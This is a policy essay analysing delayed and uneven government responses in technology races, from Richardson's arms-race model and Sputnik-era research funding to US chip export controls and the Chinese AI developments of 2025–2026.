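The players in a race model see where their rival stands and can change pace in the next round, but a government takes longer. Its agencies have to notice the rival's advance, its legislature has to vote money, and somebody has to build the laboratory or train the engineers. This policy delay, the time between a change in the rival's position and the effect of the response, can last several years. Kennedy's request for more Minuteman capacity came three and a half years after Sputnik, by which time his own defence secretary saw no missile gap. Even a government that responds in proportion to what it sees can swing between doing too much and too little, because its measures take effect after the situation has changed.

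### Why rivalry alone does not produce cycles

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson devised the classic mathematical model of an arms race. In it, each country adds weapons in response to its rival's, cuts back because of the cost of its own, and also arms out of a fixed hostility. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give the two equations, which in slightly different letters are:

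rate of change of *x* = *p* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *q* × *x* − *b* × *y* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' armaments, *p* and *q* measure how strongly each reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure how much cost restrains them, and *g* and *h* stand for hostility. After a disturbance, armaments move towards or away from their balance at two growth rates:

(−(*a* + *b*) ± √((*a* − *b*)² + 4*pq*)) / 2

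The model can cycle only if the number under the square root is negative, which would make the growth rates complex. But a square is never negative, and *pq* is positive as long as each country arms in response to the other, so the growth rates are always real and the model cannot cycle. If *a* and *b* are both 0.6 and *p* and *q* are both 0.4, the rates are −0.2 and −1, and any disturbance dies away. If fear raises *p* and *q* to 0.8, the rates are 0.2 and −1.4, and the race escalates without limit.

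Swings are more likely to come from late corrections than from rivals reacting in opposite ways. Cycles would be possible if one country armed in response to its rival while the other disarmed, as a discouraged follower might, but the experiments with patent races gave little reason to expect that.

### Correcting too late

Suppose a government watches the gap between where its country stands and where it wants the country to stand, and tries to close it. The simplest model with a delay is:

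rate of change of the gap now = −*k* × (the gap *τ* years ago)

Here *τ* is the policy delay and *k* is the response strength, meaning how much policy changes for a given observed gap. *Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells* explains the effect of delay with the example of a person who walks towards a mark on the ground but notices late that he has reached it. He walks past the mark, turns round, and passes it again on the way back.

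The outcome depends only on *k* multiplied by *τ*, as Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out:

- up to about 0.37 (1/e), the gap closes smoothly;
- between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), the country overshoots, in swings that shrink;
- above 1.57, the swings grow.

For example, a country with a policy delay of two years wants to stay level with its rival, which suddenly moves 12 months ahead. The table shows how many months behind the country is afterwards. Negative numbers mean it is ahead.

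| Response strength (*k*) | *kτ* | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 12 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 0 | −6 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | −12 | −12 | 20 | 12 | −31 |

With *k* at 0.15, the country never overshoots, but it is still more than three months behind after eight years. With *k* at 0.5, it draws level after four years, then keeps gaining for two more and gets six months ahead, because the government is acting on two-year-old reports. It then eases off and falls almost three months behind again before the swings fade. With *k* at 1, it draws level after three years and is 18 months ahead after five, but then relaxes for so long that it falls 25 months behind. Each later swing is about 38% larger than the one before.

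Either a shorter delay or a milder response restores stability, but a shorter delay is more attractive. With a two-year delay, the correction is smooth only if *k* is below about 0.18, and a response that mild leaves the country exposed for years. With a four-month delay, a government with *k* at 1 would never overshoot, and two years after the rival's advance it would be less than a month behind.

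This model is an illustration. The values of *k* are invented, and no government follows such a mechanical rule. The model also treats a lead as something to give up, which is reasonable only because holding a lead costs money.

The fixed delay is another simplification, since a government can issue an order within weeks but a chip factory takes years. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, found that a feedback loop is more stable with a spread of delays than with a single one. If short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare (an exponential distribution), the swings never grow, however long the average delay is. But overshooting starts at a slightly lower threshold than with a fixed delay, once *k* times the average delay exceeds 0.25.

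The model's government also ignores measures it has already started. If it counted them, it could respond strongly and still stop in time. People are bad at accounting for actions that are still under way. In an experiment in John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), players ran a supply chain in which goods took weeks to arrive. They kept ordering as if they had forgotten what was already on its way, and their costs were about ten times as high as they needed to be.

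Near the point where swings start to grow, one full cycle takes about four times the delay. *When is star formation episodic?* (2008) applies this rule to galaxies. A two-year delay would therefore produce swings of roughly eight years. The alarms over R1 and K3 came eighteen months apart, which would fit a delay of four or five months, but a federal budget takes much longer than that. The timing of the alarms probably depended on when Chinese models were released and had little to do with late corrections.

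Adding a delay to Richardson's equations also makes cycles possible. When the two countries are alike, the difference between their forces follows the simple delay equation, with *k* equal to *a* + *p*. At the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.4, *k* is 1, so the balance breaks down if the delay exceeds 1.57 years. Hill had earlier put the limit three times as high, an error Faria and Martynyuk corrected. They concluded that beyond a certain delay peace is impossible even if both sides want it. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) derives the same limit for corrections by institutions.

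That conclusion depends on the debatable assumption that each country reacts late to its own armaments as well as its rival's. If a finance ministry felt the cost of its own weapons at once, and only news of the rival arrived late, the delay could not destabilise an otherwise stable race. Knowing its own position promptly may therefore matter as much to a country as good intelligence about its rival.

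### What Sputnik bought

Three American programmes after Sputnik show how much a government can spend once it is alarmed. Congress created NASA in 1958, and in 1961 Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon before the decade ended. NASA's spending reached about $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of the federal budget. Spending was already falling when astronauts landed in 1969, and by 1975 it was below 1% of the budget.

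The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in February 1958 with about $520 million, mostly for space and missiles. ARPA soon lost its civilian space work to NASA and much of its other work to the armed services. It survived by supporting more speculative research, including computer science. In 1969 it switched on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which Congress did not have in mind when it voted for the agency in 1958.

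The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958, authorised roughly $1 billion over several years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal money for education had wanted something similar well before Sputnik. Funding for existing agencies also grew. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, received $40 million in fiscal year 1957, $138 million in 1959 and $495 million in 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Congress cut the NSF's funding to $400 million the next year.

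Researchers who had trained during the boom suffered most from the retreat. A doctorate takes years, so many students who entered physics when money was plentiful finished when it was scarce. In 1971, according to the historian David Kaiser, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 jobs at the profession's placement service. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) explained similar cycles in engineering by the delay between choosing a degree and finishing it. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen later disputed this in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). They found that students anticipated their prospects better than Freeman had assumed, and that shifts in demand explained much of the fluctuation. Government research spending caused some of these shifts, so a steadier budget would have helped under either explanation.

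Economists disagree about how much the spending returned. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify research money that places received for reasons unrelated to their own economic prospects. Work by NASA contractors raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. But the programme's overall economic effects were modest, and Kantor described the results as "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume" (Florida State University, 2026).

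Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens reached a more favourable result for public research in general in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They studied changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of well over 100% on non-defence research, but did not find a comparable benefit from defence research. The two studies are compatible because the Moon programme spent much of its money building and testing rockets, and a new rocket engine has fewer uses elsewhere than a new result in chemistry or computing.

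Apollo achieved the government's main goal, which was to beat the Soviet Union, but neither study measures that. Whether the program was a panicked response depends on how much the prestige of winning was worth in 1961, which a manufacturing survey cannot measure.

### The Fifth Generation

In the 1980s Japan became the rival that Americans feared, and the technology was already AI. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so the ministry's ambitions looked credible. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate the industry and called for an American response. Feigenbaum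 had helped found companies that sold the kind of AI he recommended.

Britain and the United States both responded in 1983.

| Programme | Aims | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Parallel computers that reason by logic | About $400 million | Working prototypes but hardly any commercial use |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States, 1983–93 | A driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a naval battle planner, plus the chips and software behind them | About $1 billion | Progress in parallel computing and computer vision, but not the general machine intelligence it sought |
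| Alvey Programme, Britain, 1983–88 | Advanced chips, better software, knowledge-based systems and easier interfaces | £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million | Trained researchers and links between universities and companies, but no revival of the British computer industry |

The American programme was not necessarily a panicked response, even though it cost more than twice as much as the project it was supposed to answer. It came to about $100 million a year, a tiny part of the Pentagon's research budget, and Robert Kahn, who planned it at DARPA, had his own reasons for wanting it. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), treats the Japanese threat largely as a way of selling the plan. A modest increase in computer research was easy to justify in 1983, but promising Congress specific machines on a schedule was much harder, because nobody knew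 how to build them.

Those promises made the programme vulnerable. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding sharply because he had concluded that expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) were little more than clever programming. He was mostly right about them, but in 1989 a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, funded partly by DARPA, showed that a small neural network could steer a van. Neural networks became the basis of today's AI, so the cuts hit the field as it was starting to produce something better than expert systems.

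British policy had swung even further. After a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the government largely stopped supporting AI research, and ten years later it had to use the Alvey programme to rebuild some of the research capacity Britain had lost. The government then declined to fund a successor on the scale that an official committee had recommended. Japan ended its own project in 1992 and offered the software for free, but by then few people wanted it.

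The British and American retreats began years before the Japanese project ended, so its failure did not cause them. Disappointed expectations explain them better. A delayed response to a rival can produce swings, but so can overpromising to get a programme started.

### Money promised and money paid

When the US Congress authorises a sum for research, it permits spending up to that amount but doesn't provide the money, which it must then appropriate in a separate yearly budget. Legislators can therefore respond to an alarm immediately by authorising a large sum and leave the cost to later budgets.

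Since 2002, Congress has passed four laws authorising large funding increases for the NSF, each partly out of concern about America's technological position. The table adds up the yearly figures from the Congressional Research Service, with the 2026 appropriation taken from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

| Law | Fiscal years | Authorised for the NSF | Appropriated | Share paid |
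|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Authorization Act (2002) | 2003–07 | $37.7 billion | $27.9 billion | 74% |
| America COMPETES Act (2007) | 2008–10 | $22.1 billion | $19.5 billion | 88% |
| COMPETES Reauthorization Act (2010) | 2011–13 | $23.5 billion | $20.7 billion | 88% |
| CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | 2023–26 | $62.1 billion | $35.7 billion | 58% |

These figures leave out emergency money. The 2009 economic stimulus, which was driven by fear of a depression rather than of foreign competition, gave the NSF another $3 billion. That was enough to lift its total for 2008–10 slightly above what the COMPETES Act had authorised. A supplement of about $1 billion in 2023 made less difference to funding under the CHIPS and Science Act.

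The NSF's shortfall under the 2022 law has grown every year. The agency received 74% of its authorised budget in 2023 (83% with supplemental funding), 58% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 49% in 2026. Other agencies fell short too. For 2023, the law authorised a combined $22.4 billion for the NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress provided $19.6 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*.

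For 2027 the law authorises $18.9 billion for the NSF, but the White House has asked for just under $4 billion. The NSF estimates that this would cut the share of proposals it can fund from 18% to 7%. Congress is unlikely to go that far. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20% cut, while the Senate's draft contains a modest increase. By late November the House had passed three of its twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate had passed none (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). A temporary measure keeps agencies near their 2026 budgets until 11 December, and the White House is preparing for an extension to 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Temporary measures usually prevent agencies from starting new projects, which adds to the policy delay.

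A government that funds a programme below its authorised level may not be complacent, because the authorised sum may have been too high. Legislators have little reason to set a realistic sum when they expect a later budget to cut it. But a government that considered a programme necessary in 2022 and pays for half of it in 2026 should be able to point to evidence that the need has shrunk, and China's progress in AI since 2022 suggests that the need has grown.

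The CHIPS and Science Act also included about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, which Congress appropriated in the act itself. Chip manufacturers, unlike the scientists, therefore did not have to persuade Congress to fund them again every year. Both halves of the law came from the same concern about China, so the way Congress wrote the law affected funding more than its level of concern did.

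### Paying for AI since 2025

The largest federal research programme for AI announced in this period is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by giving scientists AI tools, data and supercomputers. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Darío Gil, the mission's director, has warned that the country must not fall behind China in this field.

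| Date | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million | Appropriations for scientific data and for AI in nuclear security, which predate the mission |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department awards, largely to national laboratories |
| March 2026 | $293 million | A call for research proposals |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | A White House request for a new AI and quantum office |
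| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies, including data and use of facilities as well as money |
| November 2026 | $468 million | The ceiling in a Senate draft for 2027 |

These sums overlap, so they cannot be added up. The smaller ones are mostly real. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported the December awards, and *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) reported that the Energy Department had selected 278 projects from its call by July 2026. The $5 billion is much harder to assess. When the White House announced it, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget, so the agencies could only commit money they already had or hoped to receive.

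Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The White House had planned to fund it from the 2021 infrastructure law, and the request included nothing for the American Science Cloud, which the department calls the "cornerstone" of the mission's computing platform, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, but as computing time, model access and similar help. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the mission's scale. The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, had said in April that it needed "a lot more" but found it hard to say how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

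The Genesis Mission therefore has some money, but much less than its announcements imply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests American and foreign models, is far smaller but might do more to prevent overreaction. Its budget is about $11 million, and the White House has asked for $27 million. Better tests would reveal a rival's advance sooner, at about 2% of the cost of the failed AI and quantum request.

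### Does research need alarm?

Few voters press for basic research, and its benefits are distant and uncertain, so many of its supporters have concluded that only a frightening rival will persuade Congress to fund it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a version of this argument for the Genesis Mission, saying that America's greatest scientific achievements "have been born of national mobilizations".

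The NSF's budget after Sputnik is good evidence for the claim. In 2023 prices, its appropriation rose from $335 million in 1957 to almost $3.5 billion in 1966. A cut in 1969 brought it down to $2.6 billion, still nearly eight times the 1957 figure. The alarm over Sputnik also led to the creation of ARPA, which later funded research its founders had not imagined. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that research contracts during the Second World War similarly helped create centres of invention that lasted for decades. A wasteful surge may be worth having if the realistic alternative is no research at all.

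But the NSF's later budgets show that research funding can grow without a frightening rival. The agency's fastest five-year growth since the 1960s came between 1998 and 2003, when its appropriation rose 42% after inflation. The Soviet Union was gone, few Americans saw China as a technological equal, and the federal budget was in surplus for most of those years. Congress also doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health over the same period, to fight disease.

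Concern about rivals has not reliably increased research funding either. Adjusted for inflation, the NSF's 2025 appropriation was only $195 million more than in 2003, even though four laws had promised large increases. By the same price index, its 2026 appropriation was about $270 million less than in 2003. Supporters of the claim could reply that these worries were mild and that only a shock like Sputnik counts. They may be right, but nobody can arrange a shock of the right size, so alarm is a poor strategy for funding research.

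Alarm can also shift money between programs without adding any. The budget that asked for $1.2 billion for AI and quantum research also proposed cutting the NSF by 55% and the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but told Liu that he worried about the proposed cuts, because the NSF had paid for decades of research behind today's AI. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Even if he is right about his office, a government can spend heavily on current AI while cutting the research that the next generation will need.

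A surge in funding can do damage even when fear didn't cause it. The National Institutes of Health budget abruptly stopped growing after it doubled, when universities had already hired researchers and put up buildings in the expectation of more money. Freeman and John Van Reenen found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had caused serious problems for researchers. Young scientists had entered a growing field and then had to compete for grants in a stagnant one, much as the physicists had around 1970.

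## How Washington has responded to Chinese AI, 2025–2026

Congress controls research budgets, but the executive branch can restrict chip exports or blacklist a foreign company on its own authority, sometimes within days. Washington has relied mainly on these powers to respond to Chinese AI since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Whether officials used them proportionately depends partly on how far behind China was at the time, and estimates of that gap range from two months to more than a year.

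### How far behind is China?

Estimates can disagree even about a single model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used an index from Artificial Analysis and placed the same model 2.2 months behind.

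The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind when the questions were private, but only 4 to 6 months when they were public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

Analysts also convert scores into months in different ways. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. But it also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since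 late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take almost seven months.

Both ways of converting a score gap into time can be right, because American models improve in jumps. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks later, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). On the day Fable 5.2 came out, a Chinese model level with Fable 5.1 would have been about ten weeks behind by release date but almost seven months behind at the usual rate of improvement.

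Often no American model has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can use the American model with the next higher score, which makes the gap look shorter, or the one with the next lower score, which makes it look longer. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to compare smooth trend lines.

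The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since the first closed model to match or beat each open-weight model's score became publicly available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so an estimate made just after a launch will look the most alarming.

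These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released. American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate.

The lowest estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI deserve some suspicion. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months but does not explain the calculation. Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). That figure doesn't show how long it would take to close the gap, and on an easy test even a large difference in ability may barely affect the score.

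Estimates that put China more than a year behind the United States in AI mostly describe the past or a hypothetical present. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that America's leading labs have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation cuts that lead in half, ChinaTalk reports. China might therefore be roughly a year behind if it could not learn from American models.

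| Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months |
| Graylin | Leading models, spring 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
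| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese models, allowing for unreleased American ones | 9 months |

For early December 2026, three to seven months is a reasonable range for released models, with perhaps two more for unreleased ones.

### R1 and the chip reversals

By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Raschka made this comparison much later, but officials could have made a similar estimate at the time from public test scores.

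Investors reacted to DeepSeek far more strongly than the government did. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss in American stock market history (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). DeepSeek had said it trained its model for only $6 million, so investors feared AI companies would need fewer chips. Stocks partly recovered within the week (Froman 2025, *DeepSeek*). President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and the Navy, NASA and several states barred DeepSeek's app from their devices.

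In Froman's collection of expert reactions to R1, the China specialist Rush Doshi described two camps on chip export controls. One thought DeepSeek had secretly relied on restricted chips, which meant that the controls still mattered. The other thought the controls were a mistake because DeepSeek had got round them, either by acquiring chips anyway or by needing fewer. Doshi considered it too early to weaken the controls. He added that DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from enforcement loopholes that the government could in theory close.

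The government did not change its chip controls for eleven weeks. Then, in April 2025, it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls, which halted sales to China. In July it promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had made this part of a trade deal for Chinese rare earth magnets. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

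About a week after the July reversal, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In it, the administration promised lighter regulation and faster data centre construction, and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. A less prominent section directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which it has continued to do. Later that year, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind American models.

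In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure in the export rules. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

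Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Beijing also required Chinese companies to seek its approval. According to Graylin, remarks by Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had sold none by the spring. Nvidia later said it had made "limited shipments".

The administration also held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence.

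### Kimi K3 and the distillation charge

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights due eleven days later. Axios reported that American policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind on the day its weights came out.

Officials responded within a week, mostly by alleging theft. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and could sanction the companies responsible, MeriTalk reported. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, in a post quoted by Lawfare. Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted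 to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A White House official added that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of K3's hacking ability. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. But K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if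 someone gave it access.

This gave officials a good reason to hurry. Once Moonshot published the weights, nobody could recall them, so any measure to prevent the release had to come within eleven days. A model can be dangerous without matching the best American one. In November, Epoch AI reported that an older Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A threat of sanctions is also easy to make and easy to withdraw.

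Evidence of distillation had been building for months. In February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to free-ride on American models, Asia Times reported. That month Anthropic described Chinese campaigns involving about 16 million exchanges with its models, most of them by MiniMax, according to ChinaTalk. In September Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Although these accounts come from competitors of the accused companies, they are specific.

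Attempts to stop the practice have also produced some evidence. Anthropic said its defences, including hiding its models' full reasoning, had cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Chinese company, Z.AI, then missed its November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Those safeguards should not have delayed Z.AI unless it depended on American outputs.

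The case against Moonshot over K3 is weaker. Critics pointed out that officials had published no proof and that nobody owns a copyright in a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Traces of an American model are not conclusive either, since a model can pick them up from AI-written text on the public web. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release and K3's launch. But Axios dated Fable 5's arrival to June, and even a short gap wouldn't rule out distillation, because a developer can add distilled data late in training or take it from older models.

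American developers train on other companies' outputs too. Asia Times noted that Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. The administration responded by accepting distillation in general and objecting only when a company does it covertly and on an industrial scale. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the method of access the main issue, so officials needed to show how Moonshot had obtained its data.

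Distillation probably does not explain most of China's progress. In April, Kyle Chan told the House committee on China that the distillation campaigns were serious, but that distillation could improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs were making genuine innovations (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in the model's design, and China's Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation charge.

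### From "at least a year" to Shenzhen

After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two years (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). None of the current estimates in the table reaches a year, even allowing for unreleased models. That same month, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind.

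Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to share technology with China, and also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had drawn a similar conclusion from a much smaller estimate of the lead, saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. If America cannot slow down whether its lead is six months or a year, the size of the lead has little effect on the conclusion.

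On 16 November, hours before Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which the export rules had allowed. Bessent had pushed for this restriction for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who were sceptical of a trade conflict slowed him down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The rule came after a scandal linked Nvidia's chief executive to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities accuse of helping to divert chips to China.

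A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need a licence, with exceptions for American companies. Commerce issued the rule, but Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting.

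Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Back in Washington the next day, Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access. The H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy. Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026) reports that he played down the risk by pointing to a "paucity of orders" from China, whose own chips he thought were probably many years behind. Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s to China that week, although it had approval to sell them.

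| Event | Best measurement of the gap | What officials said | What they did, and whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | About 4 months | A "wake-up call" | Barred the app from some government devices; no change to chip controls for eleven weeks |
| H20 chips, April–August 2025 | No official estimate | Sales were part of a deal for magnets | Halted sales in April, reversed in July |
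| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No official estimate | America must win the race | CAISI's tests of Chinese models continue; the promised closing of chip loopholes took until November 2026 |
| H200 chips, December 2025–May 2026 | About 4 months for open-weight models | Strict conditions would protect security | Approved about 880,000 chips; the policy stands, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Proposed blacklisting of DeepSeek, June 2026 | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Little in public | Held off |
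| Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 3 months overall, but well behind in hacking | Sanctions "on the table" | No public sign of sanctions on Moonshot by early December |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | 3–6 months | Ahead by "at least a year" | No change to chip controls |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | About 2 months overall, 6–7 in hacking | "Proper" restrictions "in place" | Restricted remote access from 19 November |

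The limit on remote access is the main measure in force among those that officials threatened or proposed. Commerce also put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but without a designation it has applied to other companies suspected of diverting chips. A former official argued that this left the listing with almost no effect, but according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, other rules would still cut the company off. The White House has not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models.

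### Three explanations for the record

Washington's policy did not consistently follow the measured gap between Chinese and American AI. The H20 restriction did follow a Chinese advance, since it came soon after R1. But Washington opened H200 sales when the gap was only about four months, well below Epoch's long-run average. The November rule came just after K3.1 Pro got within 64 days of the frontier, closer than R1 or K3 at their releases, but the timing looks like a coincidence. Bessent had wanted the rule for months, and Trump said that week that America was leading "by quite a bit".

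A government also cannot respond in proportion to a gap if it has not decided how large a lead it wants. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of what China might do has more influence than the benchmarks.

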